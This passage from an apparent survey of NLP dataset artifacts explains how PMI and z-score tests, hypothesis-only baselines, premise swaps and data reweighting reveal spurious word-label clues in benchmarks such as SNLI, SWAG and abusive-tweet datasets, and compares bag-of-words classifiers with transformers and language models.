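Here n is the number of times the word occurs, and p0 is 1/3 for SNLI. The rare invented word has z = (1 − 0.333) / sqrt(0.222 / 5), or about 3.2. The common one has z = (0.4 − 0.333) / sqrt(0.222 / 3,600), or about 8.5.

A z of 3.2 would be strong evidence if only one word were tested. But SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so at the usual 1% level about 280 would pass by chance even if no word were related to a label. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of words tested. This raises the threshold for z to about 5, which the common word easily exceeds but the rare one doesn't reach.

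z isn't reliable for the rare word, because the formula treats the share as normally distributed, and five occurrences are too few for that. The exact probability that all five occurrences have a given label by chance is (1/3)^5, or 1 in 243. Among 1,000 unrelated words that occur five times each, about 12 would occur with only one label, which could be any of the three. A word found with only one label needs 14 occurrences to pass the corrected test.

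Real words change places in the same way. This table applies both scores to shares and counts from Proebsting and Poliak's SNLI sample:

| Word | Label | Share with that label | Occurrences | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| motion | entailment | 97% | 32 | 1.07 | 7.6 |
| Nobody | contradiction | 93% | 592 | 1.03 | 31 |
| tall | neutral | 85% | 418 | 0.94 | 22 |
| sleeping | contradiction | 84% | 1,747 | 0.92 | 45 |
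| balances | entailment | 82% | 11 | 0.90 | 3.4 |

PMI ranks "motion" first and "sleeping" fourth, but "sleeping" is far ahead by z. Proebsting and Poliak list "balances" among the ten main entailment words, but its z isn't significant.

The test also finds words that a PMI list leaves out. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for neutral hypotheses are "for" and "to", and the top word for entailment is "there". Proebsting and Poliak list none of these words for SNLI, because they required at least 80% of the hypotheses containing a word to have the same label. "For" and "to" presumably come from purpose clauses, as in "to catch a stick". Length may also contribute. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and a longer sentence has more room for any common word. The pattern is stronger in GPT-4's version, where 85% of the hypotheses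 with "to" and 89% of those with "for" are neutral, so both words meet the 80% cutoff.

Gardner and colleagues checked whether such words affect trained models. For each label they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave each word alone to ALBERT, a pretrained network fine-tuned on SNLI, with the other half of the input empty. The high-z words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points more than the low-z words for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. The high-z words probably include both strong clues such as "nobody" and weak ones such as "for", so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weak ones. Gardner and colleagues also concede that a one-word input is unnatural and that a model may treat the word differently in a sentence.

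A word can have a high z without being an artifact. The test assumes that in sound data every word would occur equally often with every label, and how reasonable that is depends on the task. Even for SNLI it is slightly too strict, because sentences with vague words do follow from more captions. The test also treats every occurrence as independent, but Gardner and colleagues count a word twice if it occurs twice in one sentence, and a single worker with a favourite phrase can supply dozens of occurrences. Both make the effective n smaller than the count, so z is too high.

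### How a small bias becomes detectable

Gardner and colleagues also worked out how large z should be if the people who write the examples are slightly biased. Their model has two labels, and without bias the word occurs equally often with both. A writer thinks of an example at random. If it contains the word and has the "wrong" label, the writer rejects it with probability r and thinks of another. For instance, someone writing film reviews might discard some of the negative ones that contain "amazing".

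Suppose the writer thinks of 200 examples containing the word, 100 with each label. All 100 with the favoured label survive, and of the others 100(1 − r) do. The replacements come from the same source and go through the same filter, so they don't change the proportions. The word's share with the favoured label is therefore

p = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 this is 0.5, and with r = 1 the word occurs with only one label. If the writer rejects one in five, r is 0.2 and p is 1 / 1.8, or 0.556. Since p0 is 0.5, the expected z is

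z = (0.556 − 0.5) / sqrt(0.25 / n) = 0.111 × sqrt(n)

which reaches the threshold of 5 when n is about 2,000. A word with this bias that occurs 200 times would have an expected z of only 1.6, and the test would almost certainly miss it.

At 2,000 occurrences, the test still detects the bias only about half the time, because the observed share varies around 0.556. Its variance is p(1 − p)/n, or (1 − r)/((2 − r)² n). (The formula printed in *Competency Problems* has an extra square on the first factor, which would halve the standard error here.) Detecting the bias 95% of the time takes about 3,500 occurrences.

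With three labels, if the writer rejects examples of both unfavoured labels at the same rate r, the share becomes 1 / (3 − 2r). The invented word with a share of 40% then corresponds to a writer who rejects a quarter of the unfavoured examples.

More data from the same writers doesn't reduce the bias, since p depends only on r. But z grows with the square root of n, so a larger dataset has more significant words even if its writers are no more biased. When Gardner and colleagues cut SNLI's training data to 24% of its size, far fewer words passed the test. Comparing two datasets by how many words pass is misleading unless the datasets are of similar size.

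### Reading the weights of a classifier

Instead of computing association scores, a researcher can train a bag-of-words model and rank the words by weight. With Naive Bayes, this gives nearly the same list as PMI. When Naive Bayes compares two labels, a word's weight is log( p(word | label A) / p(word | label B) ), which equals the word's PMI with A minus its PMI with B. Each weight depends only on that word's counts.

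Logistic regression ranks the words differently because it doesn't "double count" words that occur together (O'Connor, 2020, *Logistic Regression Classifiers*). For example, "swimming" and "pool", from GPT-4's most common contradiction, each occur in contradictions about 92% of the time. If, for simplicity, we assume they always occur together, Naive Bayes would put the probability of contradiction at 99.6%. Logistic regression would put it at 92% and make each word look half as important as Naive Bayes does.

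A word can even have a strong association and no weight. Take an invented collection of tweets, half of them abusive. In 100 tweets, "football" occurs together with "announcer", and 90 of these are abusive. In another 100, "football" occurs without "announcer", and 50 are abusive. "Football" has a share of 140 in 200, or 70%, and a z of 5.7. But logistic regression can explain all of this with "announcer", which gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.2, while "football" gets zero. (A penalty on large weights, which most programs apply by default, would shift a little of the weight to "football".)

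So the weights describe one trained classifier, while the association scores describe the data. A small weight doesn't show that a word is harmless. If the researcher deleted "announcer" from these tweets and retrained the model, the model would rely more on "football".

### Abusive tweets about football

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 might contain as few as ten examples. Dataset builders therefore raise the proportion of abuse in their samples. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) distinguishes two methods. Boosted random sampling starts with a random sample and then adds abuse to it or selects for it, while biased sampling uses search terms or similar criteria from the start.

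Waseem and Hovy used the second method in 2016 to build what became the field's most frequently used dataset. According to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), they collected about 130,000 tweets containing one of seventeen terms and labelled a sample of them. The version Wiegand and colleagues examined has 16,165 tweets, 35% of them abusive.

Wiegand and colleagues examined the dataset because classifiers' scores on it were suspiciously high. Only 44% of its abusive tweets contain a word from a lexicon of abusive words. The rest rely on stereotypes, sarcasm and similar devices, which should be difficult for a word-count model to detect. Yet fastText reached an F1 of 80.5, averaged over the two classes, compared with only 71.8 on a dataset by Warner and Hirschberg, where 51% of the abuse contains such a word.

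Ranking words by PMI supplied the explanation. In Founta, a set of tweets collected by boosted random sampling, the ten words most strongly associated with abuse are swear words, insults and forms of the n-word. In Waseem and Hovy's data they are "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". The search had returned many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, most of them sexist, and hardly any ordinary tweets about football. Other topics in the dataset are just as narrow. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) grouped the dataset's vocabulary by topic and found one group about drivers, one about comedians and another about a television cooking contest.

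To see what a classifier learns from this, Wiegand and colleagues trained fastText on the dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but at most 5% were, so more than 90% of the flagged tweets were false positives.

They also deleted words and retrained the classifier. From the 100 words with the highest PMI, they picked 25 that they thought had nothing to do with abuse. Deleting these 25 lowered F1 from 80.5 to 74.7, and deleting the seventeen search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. The fall of about six points may understate the dataset's bias, because other words from the same topics remained and could partly replace the deleted ones. The choice of 100 was also arbitrary. Testing on other datasets was more informative. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets had an F1 between 53 and 62 on five other collections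 of abuse. Classifiers trained on Founta and on a large set of Wikipedia comments scored about 85 on each other's data.

These tweets are biased by author as well as by topic. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier can do well by recognising how three people write. Having so few authors also undermines the z-test, which would count a phrase that one account used 200 times as 200 independent observations.

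Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, object that Wiegand and colleagues compared datasets that differ in source as well as in sampling. To separate the two, they used both boosted random sampling and biased sampling by topic words on each of two collections. On Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 65.6 with boosted random sampling and 52.0 with topic words. On comments from the platform Civil Comments, it was 33.7 and 28.9. Biased sampling made abuse harder to detect in both collections, but the difference between the collections was larger, and Razo and Kübler conclude that the source can matter more than the sampling. However, their result doesn't show that Waseem and Hovy's dataset is free of bias, because selecting posts by topic from existing labelled collections can't reproduce a dataset in which most of the abuse comes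 from three accounts.

### Slurs, identity terms and topic words

PMI does not distinguish words related to abuse, such as "idiot", from unrelated words, such as "football", so a person had to make that judgment. In Warner and Hirschberg's data, nearly 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" are in abusive posts, while only 14.3% of all posts are abusive. With p0 set to 14.3%, as it should be when the labels are not equally common, z is about 30. The association is real in that dataset, but recognizing that the word isn't an insult requires knowing what it means.

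Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, made these decisions systematically. They took hate speech datasets from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront, chosen because their makers had avoided keyword searches, and averaged a rescaled PMI over the four. Averaging pushes down words that are peculiar to one platform, such as "RT", the mark of a retweet, which was among the top three on Twitter. Two annotators then sorted the 200 highest-ranking words and word fragments by whether each was potentially hateful and whether it referred to a minority:

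| | Refers to a minority | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially hateful | slurs | "idiots", "disgusting", "kill" |
| Not hateful in itself | "muslims", "women", "gay" | "people", "country", "kids" |

Only the words in the bottom row are artifacts in the sense used here. Both annotators had a background in linguistics and experience with hate speech, and they saw each word in five real posts. Even so, their agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose only to 0.83 after they discussed their differences. Some fragments were ambiguous, and the annotators disagreed about some words. Razo and Kübler had the same difficulty with the lexicon of abusive words that Wiegand and colleagues had drawn on. Three native speakers disputed 269 of the 551 words in its basic version, including "aloof" and "gossip".

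Each class of words needs different treatment. Deleting slurs would remove real evidence. Ramponi and Tonelli replaced the names of minorities in the training data with a placeholder, so that BERT could not learn to associate any particular group with hate. They then measured the false positive rate, the share of harmless posts mentioning such a group that the classifier flags. For a classifier trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront, this rate fell from 40% to 12%, while F1 fell from 67.7 to 63.1. Both measures also fell in most of their other tests. Masking the words in the bottom right of the table had mixed results.

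The loss of F1 is understandable because a post that mentions no group is less likely to meet Ramponi and Tonelli's definition of hate speech, which is an attack on a protected group or on someone for belonging to it. "Muslims" is therefore weak evidence of hate speech under this definition, and it would be weaker still as evidence of abuse if abuse included personal insults. So they recommend that every new dataset come with an "artifacts statement" that lists its most salient words, the definition of each label, and the method used to find the words.

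A word list also can't show how a word affects a model's decision. Testing that requires changing the word and keeping the rest of the sentence the same. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors, and inserted the names of seven groups into each in turn. They gave four current large language models, including DeepSeek Flash and Hy4 Preview, instructions but no training on labelled examples. All four were right more than 95% of the time, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences.

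Swapping the group named in a harmless sentence made little difference to how often the models wrongly flagged it. Older classifiers tended to treat a group's name as a sign of hate, but these models largely did not, at least on these templates, of which only 96 are harmless. Hateful sentences revealed a different bias. Hy4 missed attacks on women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same attacks on other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 did not flag "I really can't stand women like you", but flagged the same sentence about every other group.

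On the full test suite, false alarms still seemed to vary by group. Wang and Song traced the differences to reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves and which the suite includes for only some of the groups. One such word, a form of the n-word, appears in both the singular and the plural in the top ten for the Founta tweets. Wiegand and colleagues counted it among the abusive words, and Ramponi and Tonelli put reclaimed slurs in the top row of their classification. Whether the word is abusive in a given tweet depends on who is talking to whom, which word counts don't capture.

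## Two mistaken conclusions from hypothesis-only scores

A hypothesis-only score near chance does not show that a dataset is clean, and a score far above chance, as on SNLI, does not show that models trained on both sentences ignore the premise. Researchers often draw these conclusions, but there are counterexamples to both.

### Patterns across the two sentences

Feng and colleagues built two datasets with obvious patterns that a hypothesis-only baseline misses. For one, they made three copies of every SNLI example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis occurs once with each label, so a model that receives only the hypothesis can't beat chance, while one that also receives the premise can get the label directly from it.

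A premise-only baseline would expose this trick, so Feng and colleagues also made a dataset that defeats both baselines. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and only the combination determines the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
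| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs once with each label, so its PMI and z are zero. In the most extreme version of the dataset, these nine pairs are both the training set and the test set. Every partial-input baseline then scores at chance, although a lookup table with nine entries would classify every pair correctly.

A bag-of-words model that uses single words fails on this dataset even with the full input. Naive Bayes, logistic regression and fastText all add up a separate score for each word, and no model of that form can label all nine pairs correctly. Let d(w) be the score that word w adds for entailment minus the score it adds for contradiction, and let c be the same difference between the model's constants. The model prefers entailment to contradiction when the total is positive, so the three entailment pairs require

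d(A) + d(B) + c > 0

d(C) + d(D) + c > 0

d(E) + d(F) + c > 0

Adding these gives d(A) + d(B) + d(C) + d(D) + d(E) + d(F) + 3c > 0. The three contradiction pairs require

d(A) + d(F) + c < 0

d(C) + d(B) + c < 0

d(E) + d(D) + c < 0

These also use each code word once, so they add up to the same total, but that total now has to be negative, which is a contradiction. The argument works for any two of the three labels, so the model must get at least two pairs wrong. If it got only one wrong, the argument would still apply to the other two labels. In practice it does worse, because the counts are perfectly balanced and training Naive Bayes or logistic regression on the nine pairs produces a probability of one third for every label.

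Pair features solve the problem. If "A with B" has its own column, the model can give it a positive weight for entailment, and likewise for the other eight pairs. Ordinary bigrams are enough when the code words are adjacent. When they are in separate full sentences, the model needs a column for each combination of a premise word and a hypothesis word. With SNLI's vocabulary of about 28,000 words, that is nearly 800 million possible columns. A neural network can instead learn useful combinations in its hidden layers.

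Word overlap is a more natural pattern of this sort. A model might choose entailment whenever the hypothesis repeats a phrase from the premise, and a hypothesis-only baseline couldn't detect this. *Don't Learn, Ground* tests for it with 100 invented premises such as "The girl who greets the dog laughs." It follows that the girl laughs, but not that the dog does. Both hypotheses repeat three words from the premise, and "the dog laughs" copies them as an unbroken phrase. RoBERTa, fine-tuned for inference, got only 65.5% of these examples right, where chance is 50%.

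Feng and colleagues found a combined pattern in SNLI itself. Giving BERT the last noun of each premise as a hint raised its accuracy from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%. The hypothesis-only model had failed on 29.9% of the examples, so the gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of these "hard" examples. (They defined "hard" by BERT's errors, whereas Gururangan and colleagues had used fastText's.) The 15% is a net gain, so BERT may have solved more of the hard examples than that. If the noun also caused new errors on 3% of all examples, then it must have corrected BERT's errors on 7.5% of all examples, which is 25% of the hard ones.

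In one newly solved example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the added noun is "camera". Without the noun, BERT chose entailment, and the training examples closest to this one in its representations were about boys who were crying. With the noun, the closest examples were mostly about children smiling at a camera, and BERT correctly chose contradiction. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact, though it could also be weak but genuine evidence, since people usually smile for cameras. Either way, the clue is in the combination of noun and hypothesis, which a hypothesis-only baseline can't test.

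### SWAG: a low score from a weak baseline

A baseline can also miss clues contained entirely in the part of the input it receives. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) presents 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. In one of them, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage, and in the correct ending she sets her fingers on the keys. Most of the correct endings came from real captions, and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

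To avoid artifacts, the researchers generated 1,023 candidate endings per caption and selected among them by adversarial filtering. In each round, they trained classifiers on 80% of the data to tell real endings from generated ones. In the other 20%, they replaced generated endings that the classifiers labelled correctly with ones that the classifiers labelled as real. They used four simple classifiers, including a bag-of-words model and a network that relied on sentence length and the probability that the language model assigned to the text.

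After filtering, fastText scored 29.0% on SWAG using the endings alone, where chance is 25%. Zellers and colleagues contrasted this with fastText's 67.0% on SNLI and concluded that SWAG has few lexical biases, although they warned that subtle artifacts probably remained. Their best model scored 59.2% and people scored 88%, so the task looked far from solved, but BERT soon reached 86.7%.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated why by training and testing BERT on reduced versions of the questions. The table sets their results beside the earlier ones:

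| Model | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | Endings only | 29.0% |
| LSTM with ELMo | Endings only | 42.9% |
| BERT | Endings only, words shuffled | 60.4% |
| BERT | Endings only | 74.8% |
| BERT | Context and endings | 86.7% |

Given only the endings, BERT achieved 81% of its full improvement over chance (25%). When the words were also shuffled, it achieved 57% of that improvement. BERT's input was then essentially the same as a bag-of-words model's, yet it scored more than twice as high as fastText, so the words contained clues that fastText had failed to learn. A result in the original SWAG paper was already a warning, because an LSTM (a recurrent network) using pretrained ELMo word representations had scored well above chance on the endings alone.

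SWAG's problem came from the language model that wrote its wrong endings. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on endings from that model never fell below about 75%, however many endings they replaced. On endings from GPT, a stronger language model, it fell to around chance. They used GPT and BERT to build a new dataset, HellaSwag, on which BERT scored 47.3% and people 95.6%. But filtering with BERT removes only the clues that BERT can find, so the low model scores on HellaSwag in 2019 didn't prove that it was free of such clues either.

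A model may also not need the hidden part of the input because it has already learned the answer. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) examines 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies a passage of evidence with each question. On the three most recent test sets, a classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer. Yet without the evidence, six large language models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance AUC. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark, and think they most likely answered from biomedical knowledge. The classifier's low score is therefore evidence that the questions' wording contains few clues, but not that a model needs the passage to answer them.

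No single experiment could show that a dataset has no artifacts, because nobody can list every pattern that a model might use. Researchers can test narrower claims, such as whether word overlap predicts the label, by training a classifier on overlap alone. To test whether the endings alone reveal the answer, they should fine-tune the strongest available model on the endings. To find out whether a model's score depends on how one group collected its data, they need examples that another group collected by a different method.

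### Do trained models ignore the premise?

Because full models scored lower on hard examples than on easy ones, Gururangan and colleagues inferred that the models rely on artifacts. But the hard examples may be difficult for other reasons too. On a sample of 561 SNLI examples in *Don't Learn, Ground*, RoBERTa scored 98.9% on the easy ones and 83.1% on the hard ones. GPT-4o, prompted without fine-tuning for the task, scored 96.3% and 85.6%. If GPT-4o hadn't learned SNLI's artifacts from copies of the dataset on the web, most of RoBERTa's gap must have some other cause, such as ambiguous labels.

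A more direct test changes the premise and keeps the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger selected SNLI test examples that either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a fastText model given both sentences had labelled correctly, because these were the most likely to contain artifacts. They rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct. For example, the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicted the original premise, which put her in a lush green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara. One researcher edited the premises and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78.

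They made 50 edits for each change of label and tested an ordinary RoBERTa trained on both sentences:

| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | neutral | 76% |
| entailment | contradiction | 76% |
| neutral | entailment | 42% |
| neutral | contradiction | 78% |
| contradiction | entailment | 90% |
| contradiction | neutral | 78% |

A model that ignored the premise would have repeated its old answers and got nearly all of these wrong. RoBERTa averaged 73%, while the fastText model scored 16%. Srikanth and Rudinger also edited 300 examples from a related task, in which the model decides whether a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa got about 75% of those right.

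They conclude that a model can learn to use the premise in spite of the artifacts. That seems right, but 73% is well below the 91% that RoBERTa scored on the unedited test set. The errors were concentrated in hypotheses whose label had changed from neutral to entailed, many of which RoBERTa still labeled neutral. RoBERTa may have treated an added detail or motive as a sign of neutrality even when the new premise confirmed it.

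Editing by hand limits such tests to a few hundred examples. Elazar and colleagues replaced each premise with one drawn at random from the same dataset, which makes the correct answer neutral in nearly every case. They took the examples that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and measured how often it changed its answer after the swap. (They had to leave out SNLI. Its captions are so alike that two unrelated ones often seem to describe the same man or woman, and only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked were really neutral.)

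When given unrelated premises, models fine-tuned on RTE, a small inference dataset, changed at least 97% of their answers. On MultiNLI, models changed between 47% and 82%, though the lowest figure came from a model that had barely learned the task. DeBERTa-large was 91.3% accurate on ordinary MultiNLI examples but kept its original answer in nearly a third of cases when the premise was unrelated, so these models relied partly on the hypothesis alone.

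The partial-input score doesn't predict this behaviour. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, a partial-input baseline did very well, yet the full models changed their answers at least 97% of the time. Passing the swap test is also weaker evidence than failing it. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that only measures word overlap would change its answer and pass. Word overlap could also explain the result when Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs labelled "neutral" to the training data. The share of answers that T5-large changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, with no loss of accuracy, but the model may have learned either to compare the sentences properly or merely that pairs with no words in common are neutral.

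A model can also use both parts of the input without relating them. Hessel and Lee tested for this in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020), using models that classify an image together with a text. They replaced each trained model with its closest additive approximation, which scores the text and image separately and adds the scores. By the argument above, no such sum can solve the code-word dataset. On six of their seven tasks, the best model and its additive approximation predicted the same label more than 95% of the time. Those models had learned little about interactions between image and text, although they could represent them.

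How much an artifact raises a score also depends on the model, even when every model takes the same test with the same baseline score. In *JustLogic* (2025), a deductive reasoning benchmark, models decide whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given some premises. Logistic regression on TF-IDF counts got 63.2% from the statement alone. The researchers then rescored every model on examples where this shortcut couldn't help. The weaker models' scores fell a lot and the strongest models' scores fell very little, so the lead of GPT-5.5 over the much older Llama3-70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points.

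### Removing the associations from the training data

To show that an association in the training data causes a model's bias, one has to change the data, retrain the model and see whether the bias goes away. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, did this by weighting the training examples so that thousands of words would be spread as evenly as possible over the labels. An example whose label was unusual for a word it contained, such as an entailment with "nobody" in it, would typically get a larger weight.

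To measure bias in a trained model, they took the 50 words most strongly associated with each label and found the test examples that contained them. They compared the model's accuracy on examples where a word had its usual label with its accuracy on examples where it didn't. A permutation test gave the probability that accuracy would be at least this much higher for the usual labels if the model's errors were distributed at random. The table shows the results for SNLI, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing). Imbalance is the average gap between the share of a word's examples that have a given label and the share expected if the word and label were unrelated. Each p-value is the highest among three RoBERTa models.

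| Dataset | Imbalance of words | Imbalance of word pairs | p-value, original data | p-value, reweighted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QNLI | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 | 0.053 | 0.76 |
| QQP | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

On SNLI and QQP, strong evidence of bias remained after reweighting. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because small networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data were biased too. Reweighting had made word pairs less balanced, and Serrano and colleagues suggest that the models relearned the associations from these pairs. The code-word dataset is an extreme example, because its individual words are perfectly balanced but its word pairs reveal the label.

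Serrano and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to remove bias from models by reweighting or otherwise altering existing data, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. Their method reduced the average imbalance in SNLI by only 30%. In MultiNLI, where the imbalance was already low, the method increased it, so they trained no models on that dataset. The p-values also depend on the number of test examples and don't measure the size of the bias. Finally, the test assumes that examples with unusual labels are no harder in other ways, which Serrano and colleagues doubt because some of these examples may be of lower quality.

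Changing the training method instead of the data can have a similar side effect. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) planted two clues in artificial tasks. One was a single symbol that went with a label, and the other was a match between the two inputs, such as the same last number in both sequences. They then trained BERT with methods that discourage it from using the symbol, as if they didn't know about the match.

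All three methods largely stopped BERT from using the symbol, but two of them made it rely on the match instead. In the hardest number task, where BERT had to decide whether a sum was divisible by 7, 11 or 13, the share of its answers that agreed with the match rose from 69% to more than 99%. On examples with neither clue, accuracy was about 50% before and after, so BERT had never learned the task. Ravichander and colleagues could see the switch to the match only because they had planted that clue themselves, and a researcher who checked only for the symbol would have reported success.

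### Current language models

Most of these experiments used models fine-tuned on the benchmark's own training data. Large language models usually answer from instructions alone, but they may have picked up the same clues from the web or memorised the test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore made new inference examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models wrote the hypotheses, some in the style of MultiNLI and others under instructions to avoid MultiNLI's best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels.

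All eight language models in the study correctly labelled between 93% and 98% of the 148 examples without these clues, so they can evidently do the task without them. They also used the clues when they had little other information. When the researchers deleted every noun, the models kept 50 to 75% of their above-chance performance on the 168 MultiNLI-style examples, compared with 37 to 57% on the others. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", all seven models they tested this way kept more of their above-chance performance on the other examples than on the MultiNLI-style ones.

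They also trained a bag-of-words model on MultiNLI's hypotheses and used it to split the new MultiNLI-style examples. When the nouns were deleted, the language models' scores fell 11 to 28 points less on the examples that this baseline got right than on the rest. The baseline had thus identified clues that the language models could use. But a model may rely on a clue only when words are missing, so the deletions don't show how often clues determine the answer in ordinary use. Testing that would require adding or removing a clue in an otherwise intact example without changing the correct label.

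The hypotheses written to avoid the clues are also longer, so the two sets differ in more than their clues. The instructions ruled out only known clues, so these examples may contain others.

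## Movie reviews and news topics: when words are part of the task

In language inference, a model that scores well without the premise is using unintended clues to the label in the hypothesis. When a model sorts news stories by topic or reviews by sentiment, however, it sees the whole text, and many of the words are real evidence for the label. A restaurant review that contains "delicious" is probably favourable, and a news story that contains "wheat" and "bushels" is probably about grain. A bag-of-words model can therefore score well on such data either because the wording is biased or because the task is easy.

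### How close word counts come to transformers

Scherp and colleagues compared many kinds of text classifier on five standard datasets: newsgroup posts, two sets of Reuters news stories from 1987, medical abstracts sorted by disease, and single sentences from film reviews. The table shows their own results for two of these classifiers. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that used TF-IDF counts of single words. DeBERTa is a transformer, a type of neural network that represents each word according to the words around it.

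| Dataset | SVM on word counts | DeBERTa | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news, 8 topics | 97.5% | 98.3% | 0.8 |
| Reuters news, 52 topics | 94.7% | 97.1% | 2.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 83.4% | 87.6% | 4.2 |
| Medical abstracts, 23 diseases | 67.4% | 75.9% | 8.5 |
| Film review sentences, positive or negative | 76.4% | 90.0% | 13.6 |

The gap is widest for sentiment. Scherp and colleagues suggest this is because word order matters more there, as in "not good, just long". Judging by their results, order seems to be only part of the reason. An LSTM, which reads the words in order, scored 77.3% on the film sentences, the same as an SVM that counted word sequences as well as single words. The best convolutional network, which also uses word order, reached 81.5%. Most of DeBERTa's lead probably comes from pretraining, which lets it recognise words of praise that are rare or absent in the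 7,108 training sentences.

Text length also matters. The film sentences average 25 words, so a single unusual phrase may be the only sign of the writer's opinion, while a full review usually repeats that opinion in several ways. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained classifiers on 19,000 film reviews of up to about 330 words. Their SVM scored 87.8% and BERT 93.2%, a gap of 5.4 points. With only 1,700 training reviews, the gap was 7.4 points, still far smaller than on single sentences.

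Word counts are still useful for classifying texts by topic, even with much larger language models available. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of Naive Bayes on about 10,000 labelled texts per benchmark. They compared it with Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model given instructions but no labelled examples, and with a smaller Qwen model fine-tuned on labelled texts.

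| Dataset | Naive Bayes | Qwen3.6-27B, instructions only | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 89.1% | 89.0% | 93.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 71.2% | 71.8% | 76.3% |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 88.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Financial news, bullish, bearish or neutral | 81.7% | 73.0% | not tested |

Four larger language models, the biggest with a trillion parameters, scored between 83% and 88% on AG News. But Naive Bayes had an advantage over the models that worked from instructions alone, because it had learned from thousands of examples how the annotators distinguished between categories such as business and technology news. The fine-tuned model had the same advantage and beat Naive Bayes by 4 to 9 points, with the widest gap again on sentiment.

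Sada and colleagues suspect that the language models did well on Amazon reviews partly because they had seen this old public dataset in training. As support, they point to the financial data, a less widely used benchmark on which Naive Bayes won. However, the financial labels also depend more on convention. A classifier can learn from examples whether to label a headline "neutral" or mildly "bullish", but has to guess if it is given only instructions.

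TF-IDF also does well on *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of library records. It ranks first at identifying a text's register and third at assigning one of 21 subjects, ahead of several neural models with at least 335 million parameters.

### What a small gap shows

When an SVM using word counts scores 97.5% and a transformer scores 98.3%, the benchmark separates the two models poorly. On the smaller Reuters test set of 2,189 stories, the difference is 18 stories, which is close to the margin of error. Even a model that classified every story correctly would beat the SVM by only 2.5 points.

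The baseline helps check claims of progress on these tasks. TextGCN, a neural network that represents a whole collection as a graph of words and documents, led to many similar models. Logistic regression on TF-IDF-weighted word counts beat it on four of the five datasets in the review. Scherp and colleagues complain that papers on new methods now largely ignore such baselines.

A small gap between a bag-of-words model and a transformer does not show that the labels are biased. The word "wheat" is good evidence that a story is about grain, and a human reader would use it too. A small gap also does not show that the benchmark is free of artifacts, because both models may be exploiting the same ones. On 20 Newsgroups, Scherp and colleagues reported 83.7% for logistic regression and 86.9% for DistilBERT, a small transformer. When Sada and colleagues removed the headers and footers, the two models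 scored 67.3% and 67.2%. The papers' training settings also differ, but the missing headers and footers probably explain most of the drop. The gap was small in both papers, so a researcher who looked only at the gap would have missed how much the headers and footers contributed to the scores.

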